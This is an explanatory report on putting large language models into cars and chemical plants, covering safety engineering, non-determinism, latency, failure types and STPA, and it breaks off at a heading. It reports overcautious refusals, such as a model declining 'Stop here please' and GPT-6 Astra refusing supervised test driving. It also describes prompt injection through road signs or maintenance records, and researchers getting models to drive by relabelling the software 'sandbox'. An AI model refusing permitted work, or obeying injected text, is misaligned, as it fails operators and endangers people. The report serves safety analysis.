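# Large language models in safety-critical vehicles and industrial plants: risk assessment, verification and validation

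## Where language models enter vehicles and plants, and what safety engineers must show

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from very large collections of text, how to continue a piece of writing. Manufacturers are now putting these models, familiar from chatbots, into cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on physical equipment such as a car, a robot or a chemical plant. An output that is wrong or arrives too late in such a system can injure people.

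Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with this kind of danger. Its practitioners must show, with evidence, that the electronics and software on which people's safety depends will work when needed. Their methods were developed for software whose behaviour engineers can specify in full before they build it. Most of the difficulty with LLMs arises because engineers cannot specify their behaviour this way.

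Two applications illustrate the problem. One is a car assistant that turns a driver's speech into manoeuvres. The other is a plant adviser that uses readings from a chemical reactor to propose set-points, the target temperatures and pressures that the reactor's controllers hold. In each, the LLM component is the model together with its prompt, software and hardware, and it is one part of a larger system.

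### From the next word to the next movement

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually with some deliberate randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred such rounds, so longer answers take more time. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its probabilities fit real text. The usual objective, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, is to predict the next word in a sentence from all the words before it. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks.

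A vision-language-action (VLA) model extends this machinery to movement. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a VLA model for cars with two billion parameters. Encoders convert camera video, the car's recent motion and written navigation instructions into numbers that the language network can process. When the scene calls for it, the network writes a short chain of causes, such as "the van ahead is braking, so slow down". On a quiet road it skips this step to save computing time. A second network, the action expert, produces the trajectory, which is the path the car should follow over the next moments. This network is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a usable path. NVIDIA reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory on its in-car computer,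 during which a car at 120 km/h travels about six metres. In a robot, the same kind of model produces joint and gripper movements.

### What the output can reach

The danger of an LLM component depends heavily on what receives its output. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of LLMs in cars into four kinds of task, from support work such as voice recognition to real-time control. A slightly finer scale of five roles also covers plants.

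Language models in plants vary widely in how close they are to the physical equipment. Engineers generally describe that distance with the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's networks in levels. Level 0 holds the field devices, such as sensors, valves and motors. Level 1 holds the local controllers that, for example, keep one temperature steady. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and operator screens for a single process or line. Level 3 holds the systems that serve the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks. Levels 0 to 3 make up the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control the equipment.

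| Role of the model | Example in a vehicle | Example in a plant | Purdue level of the plant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool | Drafts a list of hazards for a new braking feature | Drafts questions for a safety study of a reactor | 4, the engineering office |
| Information or entertainment | Answers a passenger's question about the news | Summarises maintenance manuals for a planner | 4–5 |
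| Explanation and operator advice | Tells the driver why the car is turning | Displays a proposed reactor temperature, which an operator may enter or ignore | 3, with the advice on a level 2 screen |
| Planning | Selects "change lane left" for other software to carry out | Produces the set-points for a whole batch, which the supervisory system loads | 2–3 |
| Direct control | Outputs the trajectory that steering and brakes follow | Sends a valve position to a local controller | 1, moving devices at level 0 |

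The order reflects how directly an output reaches the machine, so it is only a rough guide to harm. Design tools rank lowest because engineers review their drafts long before anyone drives the car, but a hazard missing from a draft can still hurt someone years later.

The line between advice and planning is also less clear than it looks in a table. An operator who has accepted the plant adviser's figures every day for a year may stop checking them, and the adviser is then in effect setting the reactor's temperature. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, list this reliance among the risks of AI in OT because operators can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

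The distinction between planning and control can also blur. In Talk2Drive, an open-source research car assistant that Feakins and colleagues tested, a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, an LLM interprets them under a prompt written for the driving scenario, and the result becomes a shell command that actuates the vehicle. The model nominally only chooses a manoeuvre, but without an independent check before the vehicle carries it out, that choice carries much of the danger of direct control.

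### What is in service in late 2026

Cars have gone furthest. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). A smaller version for cars with less computing power has entered mass production. XPENG says the system makes the driving decisions and controls the vehicle. The company's chairman ranks the smaller version among China's level 2 systems. At level 2, as defined by the engineering society SAE, the car handles steering and speed while the driver stays engaged and ready to take over. "VLA" is XPENG's own label, and Gasgoo describes the core as a "physical world foundation model" without saying how much of a language model remains in it.

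XPENG is still testing its more ambitious uses. In August, 每日经济新闻's *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026) reported that a robotaxi with the same model had gained permission for road tests in Guangzhou with no safety driver at the wheel. The company has tested cars in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July. It plans the first global deliveries for the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026).

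Li Auto, another Chinese manufacturer, comes closest to the car assistant. At a launch event in June, it presented Mind-Edge, a model that runs inside the car, outputs actions directly and calls on the vehicle's hardware in real time, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026). The company also showed a car that, on a single spoken command, left an ordinary parking space, drove to a charger, charged and parked again. The demonstration shows that the output can move the car, but not how often it does so correctly.

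In Li Auto's trip-planning software, one part interprets the driver's words and another checks the result against the real world before planning a route. The newspaper reporter 孙 (2026) explains in *是‘四位一体’的结合体！”李想再谈“具身智能汽车”，理想汽车美股股价盘前上涨超2%* that Li Auto separates these tasks because a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output, could send the car down a road closed for construction.

Tesla's Grok assistant has a more limited role, answering questions, adding stops and changing the navigation route during a drive. It does not steer, but if the car's driving software follows the navigation route, changing the route changes where the car turns. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported that voice control of Tesla's driver-assistance system was still in development in July 2026. Elon Musk had said in June that it would arrive in about three months.

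European programmes are at an earlier stage. Mercedes-Benz, Volvo, the truck company Einride and the ride-hailing company Bolt all plan to use NVIDIA's Alpamayo software to help drive their vehicles. Potter notes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these projects was running as a full commercial service in October 2026. Most still needed approval from regulators. Bolt aims for at least 25,000 vehicles, but its data collection in Madrid will begin in 2027 at the earliest.

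The evidence on robots is thinner and comes mostly from laboratories. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a group at Arizona State University that first connected its humanoid robot and robot dog to LLMs and later moved to vision-language-action (VLA) models, whose outputs move the limbs. A Siemens executive told the magazine that most of what he sees is "more of a prototype", with nothing yet in mass use. That is one person's view, though it fits the rest of the article.

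LLMs are used most cautiously in plants. CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies place LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant's OT network. The models at levels 0 to 3 are mostly older and narrower, trained to predict one thing, such as when a pump will need maintenance. An LLM in the business network can move a valve only if a person acts on its output. The agencies allow for AI recommendations to operators at level 3, where the plant adviser would sit, but judge that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where models fit but not how many plants run them.

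### The vocabulary of functional safety

At Li Auto's June event, chief executive Li Xiang dismissed functional safety in conventional cars as primarily about avoiding liability. He argued that a truly intelligent machine must prioritise protecting people and be safer than a human. Safety engineers would mostly accept that goal but dispute his description of functional safety, because their discipline starts from possible injuries and works back to their causes.

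*Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car drifting towards an occupied lane or a reactor producing more heat than its cooling system can remove. *Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so it covers both rare catastrophes such as reactor meltdowns and common, usually less severe events such as car crashes. Because no system has zero risk, the National Academies call a system safe when its risk falls below the *tolerable risk*, the level that society accepts in a given setting. People accept more risk in a military aircraft than in an airliner.

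A *safety function* is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. An example in the plant is an automatic trip that shuts the feed valve when the reactor gets too hot.

Such a function can fail because a part breaks at an unpredictable time, as when a temperature sensor burns out. Engineers handle this kind of *random hardware failure* by estimating how often the part fails and fitting a spare. A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if a programmer enters the trip limit in Fahrenheit for a sensor that reports Celsius, a second, identical controller will not help because it contains the same mistake. Errors that an LLM learns in training also cause systematic failures, and a second copy of the model has the same errors.

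The international standard IEC 61508 grades the demands on a safety function using four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as one of SIL 4. Road vehicles have their own grades under ISO 26262, the *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASIL) A to D, which set how rigorously a manufacturer must develop a function. Preventing a sudden, unwanted swerve at motorway speed would typically require ASIL D, the strictest.

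The upper grades require far greater reliability than machine learning usually delivers. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems in established safety practice reach failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure counts mistakes per image and the second counts failures over a period of operation, normally an hour, so the comparison shows that there is a large gap but not exactly how large.

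Every safety claim must also state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. These conditions are called the *operational design domain*. Within that domain, *verification* checks that a component meets its stated requirements, for example that the plant adviser never proposes more than 180 °C, the limit in its specification. *Validation* checks that the finished system is safe and suitable for its intended use, including whether the requirements were right. An adviser that passes verification can still be part of a plant that fails validation, for example if the plant has switched to a catalyst that becomes unstable at 170 °C.

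### From hazard to test, and where the chain breaks

These ideas build on one another, as the overheating reactor shows. In the hazard analysis, engineers identify a runaway reaction as a hazard and assess how likely and how severe the harm would be. From this analysis, they write a requirement, perhaps that the feed valve must close within two seconds of the temperature passing 180 °C, and assign it a SIL. To meet the requirement, they design a system with two independent sensors, a controller and a valve that springs shut when it loses power. They then test the system by feeding the controller a false reading of 181 °C and timing the valve.

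Engineers often draw this work as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to the finished code, and the right arm runs up from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. Each stage on the right checks the matching stage on the left. This is meant to catch mistakes early, because they cost far more to fix later.

*Traceability* connects the stages of the V by linking every test to a requirement and every safety requirement to a hazard. If the plant later replaces the valve with a slower one, engineers can follow the links to find which requirement is in doubt and which tests to repeat. They can also find code that meets no requirement, which somebody must then justify or delete.

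All of this assumes that there is a requirement to judge an output against. Machine learning had already weakened that assumption, because a learned model takes its behaviour from examples. The National Academies describe such technologies as "not specification driven" and find that most established safeguards against systematic failures do not carry over to them. A narrow model still has something like a reference answer. For example, when a carmaker trains a network to detect pedestrians, people have labelled each training picture, and the carmaker can choose the pictures and record why it chose them.

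An upstream developer trains a general-purpose LLM on text from across the web, without a particular machine in mind. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a vehicle or plant, has little control over the data, training or testing. Feakins and colleagues point out that this disrupts the industry's usual practice of assuring a learned component throughout its life, from data collection onwards. No parameter in the model traces to a requirement about lanes or reactor temperatures, because the developer trained the model before anyone had written one.

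In their own experiment, the researchers had difficulty defining a correct response. They spoke 30 commands to Talk2Drive with each of four LLMs in turn and scored the results against keyword rules that came with the system. The best model matched the rules on 21 of the 30 commands. The researchers called this agreement rather than correctness, since a mismatch might be a dangerous choice or a better reading of what the driver meant. For "Please speed up", the rule was to change lane to the left, and all four models did so. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rule was to change lane to the right. Three models did so, and the fourth adjusted the car's speed instead, which may well have been wiser. An engineer can write and test a requirement for "Stop here please", but drivers can say anything, and the right response to the remark about the weird vehicle depends on the traffic, the road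 and what the driver had noticed.

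## Why a language model's behaviour varies, and how it fails in a machine

An LLM component may not respond to a command the same way every time, and each cause of variation needs its own remedy. The component can be non-deterministic, meaning that it can produce different outputs on different runs with the same input. This happens by design when the model samples its output at random, but rounding in its calculations can also cause it unintentionally. A driver or operator may also see behaviour change because somebody has replaced the model or edited its hidden prompt, or because the new request differs from the old one by a word or two.

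### Random sampling

At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores.

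Suppose the car assistant must pick one of three manoeuvres, and the network gives changing lane a score of 2, slowing down 1 and stopping 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 each score doubles before the software takes the exponential, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The assistant would slow down or stop instead of changing lane in about a third of runs at T = 1 and about 13% of runs at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

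A deployer who wants some randomness but also repeatable tests can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that every run gets the same draws. The diffusion network in a VLA model also starts from random numbers, so its seed must be fixed too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed controls only the sampling and does not remove differences in the arithmetic.

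### Rounding that depends on server load

A language model's outputs still vary at temperature zero, even though no tokens are drawn at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

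Rounding can change the scores a language model produces for the same request. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among its cores, and the software chooses the split partly by the size of the batch, the group of requests it is processing together. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores on a busy server and a quiet one.

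Such small differences matter only when two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, as they were at 4.3% of all steps. In a car, near-ties are most likely when the scene or the command is ambiguous.

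A language model computes each new token from the text so far, so changing one token can change everything after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that in most pairs of answers, almost nothing matched after the first difference. Many of these differences are harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, but some change the conclusion. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

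A team that tests inputs of only one length can easily miss the effect of batching and wrongly conclude that its system is deterministic. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching changed the gap between the top scores at more than half of the steps when inputs were 256 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long.

Engineers can remove most or all of this variation, though this usually makes the model run more slowly. They mainly do it by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running LLMs, both offer a mode that does this.

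| Method | Measured by | Cost or result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition, early version | Thinking Machines Lab | 42–55 seconds for a job that normally took 26; all 1,000 Feynman answers identical |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Xin and colleagues | 1.6 to 10.3 times the normal delay per token |
| Fast generation, then a check that redoes any token that differs | Gond and colleagues | Within 3% of normal speed when one request in 11 needs it |
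| Fixing only those software choices that depend on the batch | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token |
| More precise, 32-bit numbers | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | No changed tokens in 32,640 steps, for about twice the memory and computation |
| Extra training to widen the gap between the top two scores | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Share of answers that differ falls from 53.8% to 38.1%; accuracy falls by 1.3–2.9 percentage points |

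A setting labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch, how the software divided a long prompt and its reuse of earlier calculations. With one Llama model, three of the four configurations always produced identical scores. With a Gemma model, all four produced mismatched scores in every kind of test, although scores can differ without changing the words. The team's own program, Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof that these variations do not affect its scores, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

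The plant adviser, which proposes a set-point every ten minutes, can easily wait several times longer for each token. The car has much less time, but its batch never changes if its own computer handles one request at a time. The car's results can still differ from those on the developer's workstation, because different chips and software versions may add numbers in different orders. To replay an incident exactly, the carmaker needs the same chip and software as the car.

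### A new model, a new prompt or a new phrase

Behaviour can change much more when the model changes. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) connected general-purpose models to a real Toyota Corolla and had them steer it slowly round a 127-metre course of cones, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, drove with the same prompts and tools. Yet in the final trials Astra was the only one of four models to finish the course, and Sol never got past the first corner. An upgrade that improves a model's driving can also introduce a failure the old version did not have. If the upstream developer makes such a change without notice, the deployer also has a management problem.

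Different models can also interpret the same scene differently. Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance*, gave three models the same prompts and the same records of urban driving scenes with people nearby. The models differed on how severe the risk was, when to rate it as high, and even whether vulnerable road users such as pedestrians were present. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to real ambiguity in the records. If they are right, a better model would not necessarily remove it.

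Small changes of wording can have large effects even on a single model. Astra sometimes drove under a prompt that described the car as real, but consistently refused when the same information came from the tool that reported the car's state. When Ramabadran and colleagues added reassurances about the licensed driver and the earlier supervised runs, the refusals came sooner. They also told the model to return only tool calls. The car never moved in 16 conversations with that instruction, and in 12 of them Astra refused before the operator gave the signal to start.

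The researchers eventually got every model to drive by cutting most references to the physical stakes and putting the word "sandbox" in the name of the control software. They made several changes at once, so nobody knows which mattered most. The result is awkward for safety engineers because the prompt that worked also gave the model the least information about the danger.

In a car assistant, the speech recogniser can alter the wording before the LLM receives it. In the Talk2Drive tests by Feakins and colleagues, the recogniser once transcribed "You drive too aggressively" as "Drive too aggressively", which turned a complaint into something close to an order.

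### Why a repeatable model can still be wrong

Suppose that stopping was the right manoeuvre in the earlier example, where it had the lowest score. The assistant would stop in 9% of runs at T = 1, in 2% at T = 0.5 and never at T = 0. Removing the randomness would make the assistant choose the same wrong manoeuvre in every run, which is a systematic failure.

Qin and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal definition. They call a system deterministic if, with the model and its set-up held fixed, the same prompt and starting sampler state always give the same scores and tokens. They add that the definition is "not a functional-correctness specification", because a system could meet it and still produce outputs its designers never intended.

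Determinism also guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. Two camera images from a moving car are almost never identical in every pixel, and the readings from a reactor rarely repeat to the last decimal place. A deterministic model may respond quite differently to two inputs that a person could not tell apart.

Repeatability is still worth pursuing because it lets engineers replay an incident, change one thing and see whether the fault disappears. They can also rerun old tests after an update and know that any difference comes from the update. However, a safety engineer must also show that the repeatable output is acceptable.

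### Failures that matter physically

Seven kinds of language model failure can contribute directly to an injury in a vehicle or plant, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

| Failure | Example in the car assistant | Example in the plant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Changes lane when the driver asked it to slow down | Proposes more heat when the reactor needs cooling |
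| Invented fact | Reports that the next lane is clear with no sensor reading to support it | Quotes a pressure limit that is in no manual |
| Omitted warning | Leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene | Leaves a stuck valve out of its summary of the shift log |
| Refusal | Declines an order to stop | Declines to explain an emergency procedure because it mentions explosive gas |
| Late answer | Selects a turn after the car has passed the junction | Proposes cooling after the temperature has passed its limit |
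| Inconsistency over time | Begins to overtake, drops back and begins again | Alternates between two set-points, so that the reactor never settles |
| Obedience to hostile text | Follows an instruction written on a roadside sign | Follows an instruction that an attacker has added to a maintenance record |

*Wrong actions* often begin with a misreading of the scene. In eight of the 11 attempts on the DrivingBench course, the model mistook the wrong side of a line of cones for the lane. Its steering commands were consistent with that mistake, so a check of its reasoning alone might have found nothing wrong.

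An *invented fact*, or hallucination, is hard to spot because it reads like a true statement. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inherent in how LLMs work or developers can eliminate them. An *omitted warning* can be even harder to notice, because a fluent summary looks complete to anyone who has not seen the original.

Refusal is new to safety engineering. A conventional controller may break down, but it does not refuse a valid command on principle. Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and in a moving car a refusal may itself be the hazard. This training also does not reliably prevent dangerous actions. Ramabadran and colleagues cite a separate test, RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra refused only two of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm, although the same model would not drive round an empty car park.

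*Inconsistency over time* arises partly because the model computes each action afresh from the text and images it receives. Feakins and colleagues call it an open question whether a model's picture of the scene carries over from one moment to the next. A model can also fail to act on its own plan. After two failed attempts, Grok 4.6 wrote that it would send short, overlapping commands to keep the car moving, but every command in its third attempt arrived after the previous one had expired and the car had stopped.

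*Obedience to hostile text*, usually called prompt injection, is possible because an LLM receives its instructions and its data as one stream of tokens. The model has no fully reliable way to tell the deployer's instructions from a sentence in a document. An attack can therefore arrive through any channel that brings outside text into the prompt, including road signs, messages, web pages and maintenance records.

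### Thirty spoken commands

The same Talk2Drive tests provide the most detailed public measurements of a speech-to-action system. Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, published them in June 2026. A researcher spoke each command live into a laptop microphone, and the speech recogniser Whisper passed the text to the LLM, which selected a shell script. The 30 commands were split equally between motorway driving, junctions and parking. The team switched off the system's memory of earlier runs.

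| Model | Mean delay | Worst delay | Distance at 30 m/s during the mean delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 55 m | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 93 m | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 110 m | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (LLM stage only) | 105.07 s | 525 m | 19 of 30 (63%) |

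At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car with a three-second delay travels 90 metres before it begins to respond. That hardly matters if the driver wants to go a little faster, but it matters a great deal if the driver has seen an obstacle. Speech recognition alone took 1.19 to 1.63 seconds on average, or 36 to 49 metres at that speed, so much of the delay would remain even if the LLM answered instantly.

Gemini was slowest because it is a reasoning model and writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The team abandoned a test of the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was even slower, and concluded that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the delay depends on how much text a model writes, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models typically write only about 16 tokens of reasoning.

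The most striking result came when the researcher said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three models selected the stop script.

Transcription errors also led to some odd results. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", the recogniser passed an empty transcript to Claude Opus 4.5, and the system selected a change to the *left* lane. The recogniser also transcribed one English sentence as Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still chose the script that the rule expected. In both cases the system issued a command when it should probably have asked the driver to repeat the words.

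These results show that the failures can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often they do. The keyword rule is not ground truth, and thirty commands are a small sample. The researcher also spoke the commands again for each model, so the speech recogniser may have caused some of the differences between models. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The newer models are not necessarily faster. In DrivingBench, the median time to produce a movement command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Even at walking pace, the car typically moved about four metres between the camera taking the picture and the car's software accepting Astra's command. These models were doing a harder job than choosing a script, and they were connected through a phone's internet connection.

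### Whether on-board models remove the delay

A model built for driving that runs inside the car needs no internet connection and writes far less text. Its delay is the time from camera image to planned trajectory. Published figures for this delay vary widely, and several come from computers that no production car would carry.

| Model | Computer | Delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's figure | In-car computer | 160–190 ms | 5–6 m |
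| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's figure | Workstation graphics card | 99 ms | 3 m |
| Alpamayo 1, outside measurement | Workstation graphics card | 704 ms | 21 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as released → accelerated | Workstation graphics card | 717 → 151 ms | 22 → 5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as released → accelerated | Jetson Thor, an embedded computer | 3,770 → 944 ms | 113 → 28 m |
| SimWAM, standard → accelerated | Jetson AGX Orin, mounted in a vehicle | 1,710 → 870 ms | 51 → 26 m |
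| DriveWAM, standard → accelerated | Jetson AGX Orin, mounted in a vehicle | 5,105 → 3,733 ms | 153 → 112 m |
| Commit2Drive | Desktop graphics card | 217–260 ms | 7–8 m |
| FactorDrive | Data-centre processor | 3,460 ms | 104 m |

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for NVIDIA's first Alpamayo model and describes road tests in a city. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured a delay seven times longer for the released version on the same type of graphics card. The two teams probably ran differently optimised software, so a deployer who downloads the model should not expect the developer's speed.

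Li and colleagues also broke down the 717 milliseconds that Alpamayo 1.5 needed. Processing the camera images took 87 milliseconds, reading them into the language network 165, writing the short reasoning 272 and computing the trajectory 193. They saved time at every stage, for example by reusing calculations from earlier video frames. In simulation, the faster version collided and left the road less often but was in the wrong lane more often. On the embedded computer, it still took almost a second.

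The SimWAM and DriveWAM measurements, from *Trailblazer-F* (2026), concern world-action models, which are closely related to VLA models but are not language models. These measurements are therefore only a guide to what vehicle hardware can do. *Commit2Drive* (2026) and *FactorDrive* (2026) describe models that do put their decisions or reasoning into words. The two models' delays differ by a factor of more than 13, even though FactorDrive ran on the more powerful processor.

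The best on-board systems therefore reduce the distance the car travels during the delay from the tens of metres in the York results to a few metres, but they do not remove the problem. Most of the published figures are averages, whereas a safety engineer needs a limit that the delay will not exceed. FactorDrive's delay varied between scenes, perhaps because the model wrote more text for some than for others. If complicated scenes need more text, the car will respond most slowly in the scenes that leave it the least time to react.

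If a new trajectory arrives late, the car can keep following the previous one, because the Alpamayo models plan 6.4 seconds ahead. But the previous plan does not account for anything that has changed since, such as a child stepping into the road. The steering and brakes then take time to respond. In the DrivingBench car, which had an add-on steering system, the wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change while the car was rolling. For the car assistant, speech recognition must also process the driver's words before any of these steps begins.

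## Assessing the risk, from the model's role to a safety target

How much protection a machine needs from a language model's failures depends on what receives the model's output as well as on how the model can fail. Engineers therefore define what the model does and what it is allowed to change. They list the outputs that could be hazardous, trace each one to the harm it could cause, and rate the risk as if nothing in the model would prevent that harm. The rating gives a target for the safety function that must prevent the harm.

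The rating leaves out the model's good behaviour, though some researchers would include it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy, through training and internal guardrails, with designs that place as little trust in it as possible and surround it with simpler systems. They favour minimal trust because strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works inside, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They concede that minimal trust is hard to achieve in a car, where a guard may also need AI to detect other vehicles.

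### What the component may do

The definition must state what the output can change, and by how much. On the motorway, the car assistant may only choose from a short list of manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a stop. The driving software carries out the chosen manoeuvre while the driver supervises. The plant adviser proposes a cooling set-point every ten minutes for a reactor that produces heat. If the set-point is too warm, the reactor heats up, and a runaway reaction may burst the vessel.

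*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) defines a model's authority with unusual precision. Its LLM agents respond to faults in a simulated acetone plant. An agent may start a standby pump or request a reactor temperature between 325 and 340 K (52 to 67 °C). It cannot move a valve directly, change a trip threshold or bypass any of the 11 interlocks, the automatic rules that shut off parts of the plant when a reading crosses a limit. The interlocks act after the agent's request and override it. Even so, the equipment may not respond as ordered. For example, a blocked vent valve will pass too little gas even when an interlock orders it fully open.

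The researchers warn that staying within the permitted ranges does not guarantee safe operation. A set-point within its range may be harmless when all the equipment works but dangerous after a condenser has lost most of its cooling. Engineers therefore have to analyse each command together with the state of the plant when the command arrives.

### Four questions about every command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this. Many older methods start from a part that breaks and work out what follows. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA also covers accidents in which parts interact unsafely even though none has failed. This suits language models, because when an LLM selects the wrong manoeuvre, its software has still run exactly as its developers built it.

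*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out four steps: defining the losses and hazards to prevent, drawing the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out the scenarios that could lead to them. The control structure is a diagram of which part commands which and what information comes back. In the car, commands run from the driver to the assistant, then to the driving software, then to the steering and brakes. Information returns through the cameras, the speed sensor and the driver's eyes.

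For each command in the diagram, analysts ask four questions, one for each type of hazardous control action that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists.

| Question | Car assistant on a motorway | Plant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Could harm follow if the command is not given? | The driver says "stop" and the assistant selects nothing | The reactor is heating up and the adviser proposes no extra cooling |
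| Could harm follow if it is given? | The driver says "stop" and the assistant selects a change into an occupied lane | The adviser proposes warmer cooling water while the reaction is speeding up |
| Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The assistant selects a lane change after the gap has closed | The adviser proposes more feed before it proposes more cooling |
| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | The car goes on braking until it stands still in a live lane | The adviser ends the extra cooling at the first fall in temperature, before the reaction has slowed |

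The answers depend on the circumstances. Training slides from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, apply the questions to a computer that controls a chemical reactor's cooling water. Closing the water valve is a normal command, but it is unsafe while the catalyst valve is open, so an analyst who wrote only "closes the water valve" would miss the hazard.

The last step is to explain why a controller would issue the unsafe command. In STPA, the usual explanation is that the controller's *process model*, its stored picture of the equipment, is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disables the thrusters in mid-air because its data wrongly showed that the craft was on the ground.

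Engineers can list every variable in a conventional controller's process model, such as the valve's position and the last temperature reading, but they can't do this for an LLM because its information about the plant is spread across its prompt and millions or billions of numbers inside the network. They can still look for causes of unsafe commands in the LLM's inputs, such as an old temperature reading, a mistranscribed word or a missing sensor value.

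Causes can also lie in how people run the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses an LLM to help with safety analysis. It treats the LLM, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis found hazards such as unlogged calls to the model and governing rules that change between runs. Both could also occur with the plant adviser. If nobody logged the prompt behind a dangerous set-point, investigators may never learn what caused it.

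STPA shows which commands can do harm but not how much protection each one needs. Carmakers and plant operators use different methods to decide that.

### Rating the car assistant

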